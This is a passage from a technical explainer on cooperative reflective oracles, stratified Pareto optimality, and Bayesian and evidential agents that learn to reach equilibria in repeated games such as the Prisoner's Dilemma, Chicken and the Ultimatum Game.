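For this to work, some outcome has to be acceptable to everyone. The post therefore requires each fair set to come from a response rule that meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so a player must have an acceptable response to anything the others do. The theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that all players accept. To find a Pareto-optimal one, we keep the acceptable outcomes that are best for the first player, then the best of those for the second player, and so on. The definition doesn't require this order, and when several outcomes are Pareto-optimal, the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

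In the simplest example, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma feels exploited if the other gets more. The first player's fair set is x ≤ y and the second's is y ≤ x, so they have to cooperate equally often. Of these outcomes, the best for both is to cooperate every time.

When the players disagree, the rule comes from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than the player considers fair. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gets a total of 12 if both always cooperate or 8 if both always defect. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and its opponent 13, because accepting would reward the opponent for claiming a self-serving idea of fairness. But it can accept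 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, even though that deal is also uneven, because the opponent would have done better with the fair one.

*Cooperative Oracles* turns this into a fair set. Suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With our payoffs, it would get 2.1 and the other 1.8. For every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 2.1, it requires the other's payoff to be at least 0.1 below 1.8. The outcomes acceptable to both then form a kite when we plot the payoffs, and the tip of the kite is the only Pareto-optimal one. At the tip, both payoffs equal some u with

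u = 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − u),

so u is about 1.77, and both players cooperate about 77% of the time. Their greed costs them 0.23 each compared with full cooperation, but it doesn't lead to mutual defection. If only one player is greedy and the other insists on equal treatment, the outcome is the same, so the greedy player would have done better to accept equality.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests a version without the penalty, in which each player gets what the other considers its fair share. Both players in this example would then get 1.8. Another commenter objects that a player would then lose nothing by understating what it owes the other, so even slight ill will could lead it to do so. The penalty of 0.1 gives each player a small reason not to understate it.

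### Why a jailer doesn't count

A reflective oracle answers questions about every program, so a cooperative oracle can't usefully be defined as one that is Pareto-optimal for all of them. For every program with a utility function, another program has the opposite utility function, and any change that helps one hurts the other. Every reflective oracle is therefore Pareto-optimal in this sense, including those that make mirror programs defect.

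The same problem arises in a single game if two mirror programs are prisoners and a third player, the jailer, has no actions and wants the prisoners' total payoff to be as low as possible. Any increase in cooperation makes the jailer worse off, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. The third post of *Cooperative Oracles* excludes players like the jailer by considering which players depend on which. The jailer's payoff depends on the prisoners, but nothing about the prisoners depends on the jailer. In the version for oracles, one player depends on another if its program or utility function may query the oracle about the other, directly or through a chain of players.

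A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

1. The player becomes better off.
2. No player on whom it depends becomes worse off.
3. Players who don't depend on it are unaffected.

An outcome is stratified Pareto-optimal if no player has such an improvement available.

Suppose both prisoners in the jailer example cooperate half the time, and consider a change to full cooperation. The first prisoner gains, and so does the second, who is the only other player the first depends on. No player is independent of the first prisoner, so the third condition doesn't apply. The change therefore counts as an improvement for the first prisoner, even though the jailer loses. A change to mutual defection doesn't count as an improvement for the jailer, because he depends on the prisoners and they would lose. Full cooperation is the only outcome that is optimal for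 all three players.

With finitely many players, such an outcome always exists. We start with a group of players who depend only on each other, choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal for them, and fix it. We then do the same for players who depend only on that group and each other, and continue until we have covered everyone.

Garrabrant pointed to a write-up by Appel, who posts as Diffractor, when a reader asked years later whether the planned formal paper had appeared. The write-up's conditions have the same form as Garrabrant's, but its formulas reverse the order of dependence: P ≺ Q means that P depends on Q, whereas in Garrabrant's notation it means that Q depends on P. Taken literally, the second condition then protects players who depend on the one who gains. The jailer could veto any increase in cooperation, while a decrease would count as an improvement for him, since no other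 player depends on him. Mutual defection would become the only outcome that is optimal for all three. Appel's explanation in words agrees with Garrabrant's order, so the reversal seems to be a slip.

A commenter raised a different objection, that the second and third conditions together prevent every player from becoming worse off, so a stratified improvement is just a Pareto improvement with an extra requirement. The new standard would then exclude fewer outcomes than the old one, though it was meant to exclude more. The commenter is right about the prisoners' improvements if the order is taken as printed, because the jailer then falls under both conditions. With the order corrected, he falls under neither, because the conditions don't cover a player who depends on the one who gains when that player doesn't depend on him in return.

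Garrabrant acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which is that it treats dependence as all or nothing. Suppose the jailer must give one of the prisoners an extra 0.0000000001 of utility and can choose which one. The prisoners' payoffs now depend on him, so he counts as a full participant, and since he wants their total to be low, every outcome is optimal again. Intuitively, the prisoners should still ignore him. Garrabrant considered better notions of dependence the most interesting direction for further work but had not found one that handles this case.

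### Endless chains of players

With infinitely many players, there may be no stratified Pareto-optimal outcome. The third post's example has one player for every integer, and each wants to output 1 with the highest possible probability. Each player must use half the previous player's probability, unless that probability is 0, in which case any probability is allowed.

One consistent outcome is for every player to use 0. In all the others, some player is the first to use a probability above 0, and each later player uses half the probability of the one before. In either case, we can take a player who uses 0 and has only zeros before it, and raise its probability to 1. The players it depends on all come earlier in the chain, so they are unaffected. Later players may lose, but they are only spectators, so their losses don't rule out the change. Every outcome therefore allows an improvement for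 someone.

We can fix this by also accepting outcomes that are limits of optimal ones. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto-optimal for a player if outcomes that are stratified Pareto-optimal for that player come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose the player a thousand places before player 7 uses 1, and everyone before that player uses 0. Player 7 then uses 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and can't improve on this while the earlier players stay the same. As we move the player who uses 1 further back, every player's probability approaches 0, so the outcome in which everyone uses 0 is almost stratified Pareto-optimal for each player.

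Calling this outcome almost optimal seems odd when any player could go from 0 to 1 without harming anyone it depends on. The post defends the label on the grounds that players with an oracle respond to each other's probabilities without sudden jumps, so a standard of optimality should not depend on the difference between 0 and a number arbitrarily close to it.

### The theorems and a gap in the proof

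By Appel's first theorem, some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto-optimal for all players and fully stratified Pareto-optimal for every player in a well-founded group. Appel calls such an oracle a strong cooperative oracle. A well-founded group has finitely many members, who query the oracle only about each other and about members of other well-founded groups. The stronger guarantee therefore covers any ordinary game with finitely many players.

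The proof sketch applies the construction for finitely many players to sets of oracles instead of sets of outcomes. For any finite collection of players, some oracle is almost optimal for all of them, and compactness extends this to all players at once.

The second theorem connects these oracles to particular games. It says that every consistent outcome of a game comes from some reflective oracle, provided that:

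- the game has finitely many players, each with finitely many possible outputs;
- the players can query the oracle about each other but about no other players;
- they always halt;
- each player's output probabilities vary continuously with those of the others.

It follows that every Pareto-optimal outcome among the consistent ones comes from some strong cooperative oracle. Mirror programs meet all four conditions. Appel published the theorems without their proofs, saying the proofs are long and offering to post them if readers were interested.

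Continuity is the most restrictive condition. A best-responding agent in Matching Pennies switches abruptly from tails to heads when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Kakutani's theorem would allow any response at exactly 1/2, but it requires the set of possible responses to be convex. A program's responses at that point come from the oracle's random answers and may not form a convex set.

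Appel gives an example with three actions. Player A flips a fair coin. Player B queries the oracle about whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, where the oracle can answer either way. If the answer is no, B takes action 3. If it is yes, B repeats the query and takes action 1 after a second yes and action 2 after a no. If the oracle says yes with probability a, B's probabilities for the three actions are a², a(1 − a) and 1 − a:

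| Probability of yes | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| **1** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **About 0.79** | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

A convex set would also have to contain the midpoint between the first two rows, which is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. No oracle produces this midpoint, because to get 62.5% for action 1 the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.79, which makes the other two probabilities wrong.

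Appel leaves open whether the theorem needs continuity. Continuity isn't necessary in every case, because the extension theorem shows that every Nash equilibrium between best-responding agents comes from some reflective oracle, even though these agents switch abruptly. The example shows why a general proof can't treat every program the same way.

### Chicken

A cooperative oracle can do better than a Nash equilibrium only if the players submit programs that allow it. One of Appel's examples is Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each either swerves or goes straight:

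| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver swerves with probability s, going straight has an expected payoff of 3s, and swerving always gives 2. These are equal in the mixed equilibrium, so both drivers swerve with probability 2/3 and have an expected payoff of 2.

Appel's program swerves with the same probability as its opponent, unless that probability is above 5/6, in which case it goes straight. When two copies meet, both must swerve with the same probability s, which can be anything from 0 to 5/6. Each gets

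2s + 3s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s².

This is highest at s = 5/6, where it equals 25/12 (about 2.08), so a cooperative oracle makes both drivers swerve five times out of six. The gain over the equilibrium is small, but no other outcome with equal payoffs is better if the drivers randomize independently. With a different reflective oracle, both copies could go straight and crash every time.

The program also discourages threats. If an opponent throws its steering wheel out of the window and is certain to go straight, the program goes straight too, and both get 0. Against a best-responding agent, a cooperative oracle makes the program go straight and the agent swerve, for payoffs of 3 and 2. (Strictly, the second theorem doesn't cover this program because of its jump at 5/6, which a designer could replace with a steep slope.)

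### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, player A proposes how to divide $100, and player B accepts or rejects. If B rejects, both get nothing. A program for B that rejects anything below $90 would get at least $90 from a proposer that gives in. But if A's program never offers more than $10, both players get nothing.

Appel's alternative for B starts from a division that it considers fair, here $50 each. If A offers x dollars, with x below 50, B rejects the offer with probability

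r(50 − x)/(100 − x),

where r is a number between 1 and 2. Suppose A thinks that 60/40 is fair and offers $40. With r = 1, B rejects the offer with probability 10/60 = 1/6. A then expects 5/6 of $60, which is $50, and B expects 5/6 of $40, about $33.33. The disagreement costs them something, but they still reach a deal most of the time.

With r = 1, A expects $50 from any offer of $50 or less, so it neither gains nor loses by being greedy. A higher r gives A a reason to be fair. With r = 1.5, B rejects an offer of $40 a quarter of the time, so A expects only $45. B's expected share also falls, to $30.

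The rule enforces a fair division but doesn't determine which division is fair. A stricter demand leads to more rejections, while a more modest one lets more opponents take advantage. Appel mentioned the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains from a deal, as a candidate for the fair division, but knew of no algorithm that would arrive at it naturally.

### What selecting the oracle cannot do

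Cooperative oracles can help best-responding agents when a game has several equilibria. In HiLo, a cooperative oracle makes both agents play high. When several separate pairs play HiLo, it makes every pair play high, because the third condition lets one pair improve while the other games stay the same. This rules out the earlier example in which two pairs play different equilibria.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, two best-responding agents still defect, because mutual defection is the only consistent outcome and the oracle has no better one to select. For the same reason, a cooperative oracle can't help a mirror program against the biased version, which cooperates slightly less often than the mirror program does.

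The oracle also doesn't make a mirror program exploit exploitable opponents. Against a program that always cooperates, the mirror program always cooperates, although defecting would get it 3. Appel also considers an opponent that cooperates 10 percentage points more often than the player does. The player does best by cooperating 90% of the time, which gets it 2.1, but a mirror program can match this opponent's rate of cooperation only if both always cooperate, which gets it 2.

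A designer therefore still has to find the right program for each game, whereas best-responding agents follow the same rule in every game. Appel lists as an open problem how to find a comparable rule that would lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes without inviting exploitation.

### A procedure for finding a cooperative outcome

The existence proofs don't provide a way to find a Pareto-optimal outcome. *Distributed Cooperation* gives a procedure for games with finitely many players and actions, based on ideas that had circulated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The procedure divides the space of possible strategies into small cells, such as a grid over the square of possible pairs (x, y) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players then rule out cells until only one remains.

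A player rules out a cell by adopting a response rule under which it would change its strategy at every point in that cell, so no consistent outcome can lie there. But a player can't rule out cells arbitrarily, because its rule must meet Kakutani's conditions and so must allow at least one acceptable response to anything the others do.

In each round, a random draw divides the already excluded cells among the players. Each player chooses a new response rule that excludes the cells assigned to it. It may also exclude further cells, but only in order from its lowest-ranked up. Each player ranks the cells by its own payoff at the center of each cell, breaking ties so that a Pareto improvement always ranks higher.

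If another cell were a Pareto improvement on the last remaining cell, every player would have ranked it higher, so no player could have excluded it while the last cell remained. The last cell must therefore be Pareto-optimal.

The procedure can always continue while two or more cells remain. With two players, if some remaining cell has a different range of y from the second player's least favorite cell, the second player can exclude that least favorite by moving its probability toward the other range. If all the remaining cells have the same range of y, they must differ in x, and the first player can exclude its least favorite in the same way. Some division of the excluded cells makes this possible, and the random draw will eventually produce it.

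A commenter found a flaw in using the centers of cells. Suppose the last cell gives three players 2, 2 and 3 at its center, while another cell gives 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The second isn't a Pareto improvement, because the third player loses a tiny amount. But the second cell might contain a point that gives 100, 100 and 3, which is much better for two players and no worse for the third. Making the cells smaller doesn't necessarily help, because the third player's loss at the center can shrink without ever disappearing.

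The post's author agreed and suggested guaranteeing only that no other outcome would improve every player's payoff by more than some small amount. Small errors don't affect this weaker guarantee, and it would remove the need for the rule about ties, which the commenter thought unlikely to follow from any general theory of decision-making. The author had not yet proved that small enough cells provide this guarantee.

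## Agents that learn about each other with a reflective oracle

A player can query an oracle about an opponent only if it has the opponent's code. Without the code, the player has to learn from the opponent's actions, which takes many rounds. In a repeated game, the same players play the base game repeatedly, and each sees everyone's past actions. Strategies can depend on this history, and players maximize a discounted sum of payoffs. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a payoff t rounds from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same payoff now.

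A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using. After each round, it shifts probability toward the strategies that predicted the opponent's action well. It always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Learning the opponent's behavior is difficult because the opponent is also learning and choosing its actions in the same way.

### The grain of truth

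In 1993 the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer gave a condition under which such players reach an equilibrium. Each player's prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

The grain of truth can be very small, such as a prior weight of 1/1000 on the opponent's true strategy. The player's mixture of hypotheses then assigns any sequence of the opponent's actions at least 1/1000 of the probability that the true strategy assigns it. The total log loss of the player's forecasts therefore exceeds that of perfect forecasts by at most about 10 bits, however long the game lasts. If errors of some fixed size kept recurring, the excess loss would eventually pass this limit, so the errors have to fade. A 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies the stronger result that, with probability 1, the player's forecasts of the whole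 future converge to the true probabilities.

Players with accurate forecasts play best replies to nearly correct beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer concluded that such players eventually play approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

The grain-of-truth condition is easy to meet when the players have nothing to learn, as in a Nash equilibrium where each player is certain of the others' strategies. The hard problem is to find a large class of strategies that still contains the players' best replies when they are uncertain over the whole class.

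### How the best reply leaves the class

Suppose that in a repeated game of Matching Pennies, each player believes that the other either always plays heads or always plays tails, with equal probability. One best reply for the first player, who wants to match, is to play heads in round one and then keep playing whatever the opponent played in that round. One best reply for the second player is to play heads in round one and then keep playing the opposite of what the first player played in that round.

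Neither strategy is in the class, because neither always plays the same side regardless of the opponent. Both play heads in round one. In round two the first player plays heads again, and the second switches to tails. The first player has seen heads followed by tails, which had probability zero under its prior, so it cannot update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategies to the class doesn't solve the problem. Once a player considers the new strategies possible, its best reply changes, and the new best reply may be missing from the other player's class. Adding that reply changes the first player's best reply again. The class has to be a fixed point that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies in it.

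A prior can't include every strategy, because there are uncountably many and it can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Ordinary programs compute only countably many strategies, but a mixture over all of those is not computable, and the best reply to it may not be either. Giving the programs a conventional oracle doesn't solve this, because a mixture over all the strategies they can then compute is not computable with that same oracle.

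Some small classes of strategies do contain the best reply to any prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example from Kalai and Lehrer for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The class contains a grim-trigger strategy gₜ for every t, including infinity. Each gₜ cooperates for t rounds and defects afterward, but if either player defects earlier, it defects from then on. The best reply to g₅, for example, is g₄, which defects one round earlier. After a defection, the best reply is to defect forever, as every strategy in the class does. But this class is designed for one known game and leaves out almost every strategy an opponent might use.

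### Closing the loop

With a reflective oracle, the strategies of all machines that use the oracle form a class of the required kind. The argument has four steps:

1. **The class is countable.** A machine reads the history of play and outputs an action. Completion, the oracle's rule for assigning the probability that a machine never halts, turns every machine into a proper strategy. Since we can number the machines, we can list all the strategies, including every one that an ordinary program can compute.
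2. **The class contains a mixture of all its members.** Suppose we give machine k a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ. A program with the oracle can find each machine's probabilities with the halving search. It can ignore machines far down the list, because all those after the twentieth together have a weight of only about one in a million. It can therefore estimate the mixture's forecasts to any precision and sample actions from them, so the mixture is itself the strategy of some machine on the list.
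3. **A program can estimate the value of each action against this mixture.** The player combines the rules of the game with the mixture, which stands for its unknown opponent, and averages over future play. Discounting limits how far ahead it has to look. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 rounds has less than 1% of the total weight.
4. **The class contains a best reply.** Estimates alone can't settle a tie, so the player compares its actions with an oracle query, as in the one-shot game. Its strategy is then also the strategy of a machine on the list.

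Since the best reply is on the list, the other players' priors already give it positive weight.

The second step is harder if the weights add up to less than 1, as they usually do when they depend on program length. Wyeth and colleagues handle this case with a machine Q that refers to itself. Let πₖ(h) be the probability that strategy k gives to a sequence of actions h, let wₖ be its weight, and let ζ be the completed strategy of Q. After h, Q outputs action a with probability

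Σ wₖπₖ(ha) / ζ(h),

where ha is h followed by a. Q finds ζ(h) by querying the oracle about its own code, without running itself. Completion can only add to Q's output probabilities, so ζ(ha) is at least ζ(h) times this fraction, which is Σ wₖπₖ(ha). The strategy ζ therefore gives every sequence at least wₖ times the probability that strategy k gives it, for every k. This is all that learning requires, even though ζ may not be exactly a mixture.

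### What the players converge to

Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to this class. Suppose the base game has computable payoffs, all players see each other's actions, and each knows its own payoffs. Suppose also that each player models every opponent separately with ζ and plays a best reply. Then for every ε, with probability 1, there is a time after which play stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are Bayesian.

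If players of Matching Pennies care almost only about the current round, they will come to play heads and tails about equally often. A Bayesian player always has a best reply that doesn't randomize, but once neither player can predict the other better than chance, both actions have the same value, and the oracle can break the tie at random.

Earlier results had suggested that no rich class could work. John Nachbar proved that, in many games, a class can't meet four conditions at once: players learn to predict each other, the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming actions, it always contains an approximate best reply, and it satisfies a condition called purity. Purity requires that for each randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose actions the randomizing one always takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class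 violates purity. It contains a strategy that in round t queries the oracle about what machine t would do, at threshold 1/2, and does the opposite. This strategy is certain to differ from each deterministic machine t in round t, so no deterministic strategy meets the requirement for it.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another obstacle. If we add small random amounts to the payoffs, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players never randomize. But in Matching Pennies, predictable players can't both be playing best replies. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They also note that the mixture includes machines that sometimes never halt, which the oracle can complete so that the two actions have exactly equal values. This meets the objection, but the players' randomness can then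 depend on finely adjusted beliefs about programs that never halt.

The players also need to share the same oracle. If an opponent uses a different one, its strategy may fall outside the player's class, in which case the player's prior lacks a grain of truth.

### When the players don't know the game

In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved a result for players who don't know the rules of the game. They suggested that their class would also meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions when players do know the rules, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper didn't explicitly construct the class or prove that it meets those conditions.

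In an unknown game, each player has a prior over environments. An environment is everything outside the player, including the rules, payoffs and any other players, and it responds to the player's actions with observations and rewards. The players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents. Their priors still contain a grain of truth, because a game combined with the other players' strategies is also a machine with the oracle.

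A grain of truth is no longer enough for Bayesian players to converge to an equilibrium, because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous. Suppose that two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma don't know the rules, and each is nearly certain that if it ever defects, it will get 0 in every later round. With γ = 0.4, each expects 2/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.33, from always cooperating and 3 from defecting in the first round, so both cooperate forever. In fact, a player that always defected would get 3 in the first round and at least 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of at least 3.67. Their cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, but neither player ever sees anything that contradicts its belief.

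Players in a known repeated game know their payoffs, but they may be wrong about how an opponent would respond to an action they never take. As Meulemans and colleagues recount, Kalai and Lehrer proved that some Nash equilibrium produces the same observed play as play under these mistaken beliefs, but this equivalence fails in unknown games.

Thompson sampling solves the problem by adding exploration. A player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and plays the best strategy for that environment. It draws again once the discounted weight of the remaining future has fallen below a set fraction of its value at the last draw. With γ = 0.9 and a fraction of one half, this takes 7 rounds. The fraction shrinks toward zero over time, so the player keeps later draws for longer. In the example, each player eventually draws an environment in which defecting is safe, defects,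 and learns that its payoffs don't stay at 0.

The two results compare as follows:

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| **What a player knows at the start** | The rules and its own payoffs | Not even that there are other players |
| **How it plays** | Best reply to its beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| **What happens** | With probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1 |

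Thompson sampling requires prior weights that add up to 1 and that a program with the oracle can estimate, since otherwise a draw might never finish. If the oracle is limit computable, so are the strategies.

### Cooperation depends on the prior

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has several equilibria. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, because defecting is the best reply to an opponent who always defects. Two players who use g∞, which cooperates until someone defects, are also in equilibrium if they care enough about the future, meaning that γ is at least 1/2. Cooperating forever is then worth 2/(1 − γ), which is at least as much as the 3 + γ/(1 − γ) from defecting now. If γ is below 1/2, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome with our payoffs.

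The convergence theorems don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. That can depend on what the players initially expect of each other. If each player expects the opponent to play g∞ with probability w and otherwise to always defect, then cooperating in the first round is worth 2w + γ(1 − w) and defecting is worth (3 − 2γ)w + (1 − w), with all values multiplied by 1 − γ to make them averages per round. With γ = 0.9, cooperation is better if w is above 1/9.

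If both players start with w = 0.2, both cooperate forever, and if both start with w = 0.1, both defect forever. In each case, the players gave positive probability to their opponent's actual strategy from the start, and what they see only confirms it. If one player starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.1, the first cooperates once while the second defects, and both defect from then on.

The same is true with the full reflective class. Two players with γ = 0.9 cooperate in every round if their prior gives g∞ a weight of 99% and spreads the other 1% over all remaining machines, but they defect in every round if the prior gives the 99% to permanent defection instead. Both priors contain a grain of truth.

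These learners cooperate only under the threat of retaliation, as players do in ordinary repeated games. If they play only once, or care too little about later rounds, they defect even against exact copies of themselves, because each treats its opponent's current action as independent of its own.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also learn to predict itself. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with a search through all future plans. Self-AIXI, a variant that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of the search with a prediction of its own future behavior. It chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted. As it improves, it learns to predict the improvements, and under further assumptions its behavior converges to AIXI's.

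For this to work, Self-AIXI's own strategy must be in the class of strategies it makes predictions over. The 2023 paper assumed this, and Wyeth and colleagues use the reflective class to construct an example where this holds.

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by giving their agents beliefs about universes, where each universe is a single process that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agents update these beliefs on their own actions as well as their observations.

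Such an agent uses evidential decision theory. It evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it and predicting what will follow. The opponent's probability of cooperating can depend on which action the agent considers, because taking an action is evidence about which universe the agent is in. For a best-responding agent, this probability is the same for every action.

Suppose an agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and thinks that, whichever action it takes, the opponent will take the same one with probability m. It expects a payoff of 2m from cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − m) = 3 − 2m from defecting, so it cooperates if m is above 3/4. Against a known copy, m is 1, and the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If the two actions are unrelated and equally likely to match or differ, m is 1/2, and it expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

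More generally, with these payoffs the agent cooperates if the opponent's probability of cooperating is more than 1/2 higher given that the agent cooperates than given that the agent defects. If the agent is certain that the opponent will cooperate regardless, these probabilities are equal, so it defects and exploits the opponent, unlike a mirror program.

An agent playing a repeated game considers different universes it might be in. In each one, the players choose independently given the history, so only the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in connects their actions. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decide which universe they live in.

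These agents behave exactly like ordinary Bayesian agents if their priors treat their own strategy and their environment as independent. Meulemans and colleagues call an agent's beliefs coupled if its prior treats the two as dependent, and they give two reasons for having such beliefs. Agents may have a common origin, as when several AI systems are copies of the same base model, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. A masked oracle requires the opponent to make exactly the same oracle query, but coupled beliefs don't, so a copy whose code has an extra line can still count as similar.

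They also prove that a prior favoring simple universes is always coupled. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents, because the agent's description can be reused. But they prove only that some coupling exists. In our example, any m above 1/2 is a positive coupling, but cooperation requires m above 3/4. A particular pair of unrelated programs may be far less likely than a pair of copies, but there are many more unrelated pairs, and their total probability may be large.

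### The equilibria of self-predicting agents

To describe how these agents play in the long run, Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium:

- In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. What it observes doesn't contradict these beliefs.
- In an **embedded equilibrium**, each agent plays a best reply given the similarities that really exist between the agents, and all agents agree on how to evaluate actions they don't take.

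The second corresponds to a Nash equilibrium without the assumption that the other agents' strategies stay the same when one agent changes its own. Both draw on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria.

In repeated games, agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and under additional conditions to approximate embedded equilibria. The grain of truth now has to cover the whole universe, including the agent's own strategy. The agents also need what the paper calls a grain of uncertainty, which means their beliefs give every action a positive probability after every history. Otherwise they couldn't condition on some of the actions they want to evaluate. To meet this requirement, it is enough for their beliefs to include one universe in which everything happens at random.

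Learning destroys the coupling for actions that the agent keeps taking with substantial probability, because the agent learns that the players choose independently. But an agent that always cooperates never tests what would happen if it defected. Suppose that after many rounds of cooperation, the agent gives a probability of 99.9% to both players cooperating in the next round, 0.09% to both defecting, and 0.005% to each of the two mixed outcomes. Its forecasts are almost perfect, but conditional on its own defection, it gives the opponent only about a 5% probability of cooperating. Its expected payoff for the round is therefore 1.11 if it defects and almost 2 if it cooperates. If players care nothing about the future, ordinary Bayesian players of this known game would converge to defection, but this agent keeps cooperating.

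A commenter found the same weakness in the evidential equilibria of the MIRIx workshop. Beliefs about actions that almost never happen are almost unconstrained, so they can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. The embedded equilibrium is stricter because the similarities have to be real, but the general convergence guarantee is only for the subjective equilibrium. It shows that these agents can cooperate, but not that they will.

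### The inductor and Wyeth's evidential agents

These agents still need a class of universes that contains agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle framework to provide one, and introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Like Solomonoff induction, this predictor mixes over programs, but the programs may consult the predictor itself, so its hypotheses can include a universe of agents that use the same inductor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. In both approaches, programs consult something that predicts their behavior. An oracle answers whether a probability is above a threshold, while the inductor forecasts what comes next.

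Joint AIXI, which Cole Wyeth and Hutter introduced in 2025, also uses one mixture to predict its actions and observations together, then plans with those predictions. Meulemans and colleagues present their work as complementary to it. Wyeth and Hutter examined what goes wrong when the mixture is ordinary Solomonoff induction. The agent is then less computable than any of its hypotheses, so its own behavior lies outside the hypothesis class, and it can fail to learn some sequences of actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues instead built classes that include the agent and studied how such agents play against each other.

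Wyeth also proposed an evidential agent that predicts using Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. This agent should avoid the failure for the same reason that the best reply stays in the reflective class. The two approaches then choose actions by the same rule and differ mainly in whether they use an oracle or an inductor to handle self-reference.

Whether an agent makes causal or evidential choices can depend on a small detail of the formula. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the original Self-AIXI paper doesn't update the agent's beliefs on the action it is evaluating. Taken literally, the equation would make the agent a causal decision-maker for one step, though they think this was probably not the intended definition.

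### Forecasts that can replace the oracle

Kusum studies the passive part of the problem, in which a predictor with a reflective oracle forecasts a sequence of bits. The predictor is optimal if, for every hypothesis in the reflective class, it gives each sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it. The strategy ζ has the same property among strategies.

An optimal predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of what happens. Kusum's example is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits may follow no computable pattern. If the odd bits are a player's moves and the even bits are the opponent's replies, the opponent is copying the player's last move. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule when the odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts, as a player's moves do. The reflective predictor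 always learns it, because the reflective class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones, and the predictor can't keep doing worse than that hypothesis. A player can therefore learn part of an opponent's behavior even if the opponent's full strategy lies outside the class.

Every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts belongs to the reflective class, because the oracle can supply those forecasts. Kusum asks whether the converse holds, meaning that every hypothesis in the class can be computed from the forecasts alone. Optimality doesn't obviously guarantee this, since two predictors can give every sequence similar probabilities while one contains information the other lacks.

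The answer is that we can choose an optimal predictor for which the converse does hold. The construction stores the whole class in forecasts for the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110, and so on. First we number all pairs of a hypothesis and a history. If the nth pair's hypothesis gives a probability p that the next bit is 1, we set the new predictor's forecast after n − 1 ones and a zero to

1/3 + p/3.

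We recover p by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. If p is 0.6, for example, the stored forecast is about 0.533. The new predictor agrees with the old one everywhere else.

Each storage history ends with the sequence's first zero, so a sequence can pass through at most one of them. The change therefore affects at most one forecast along any sequence and lowers that sequence's probability by at most a factor of 3, a total loss of under 1.6 bits. The new predictor is still optimal, and its forecasts compute exactly the hypotheses in the reflective class.

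A program that consults this predictor can therefore reconstruct every hypothesis without querying the oracle, although it may need forecasts after histories that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the standard optimal predictor, which has nothing deliberately stored in it, has the same property, and whether any optimal predictor in the class lacks it.
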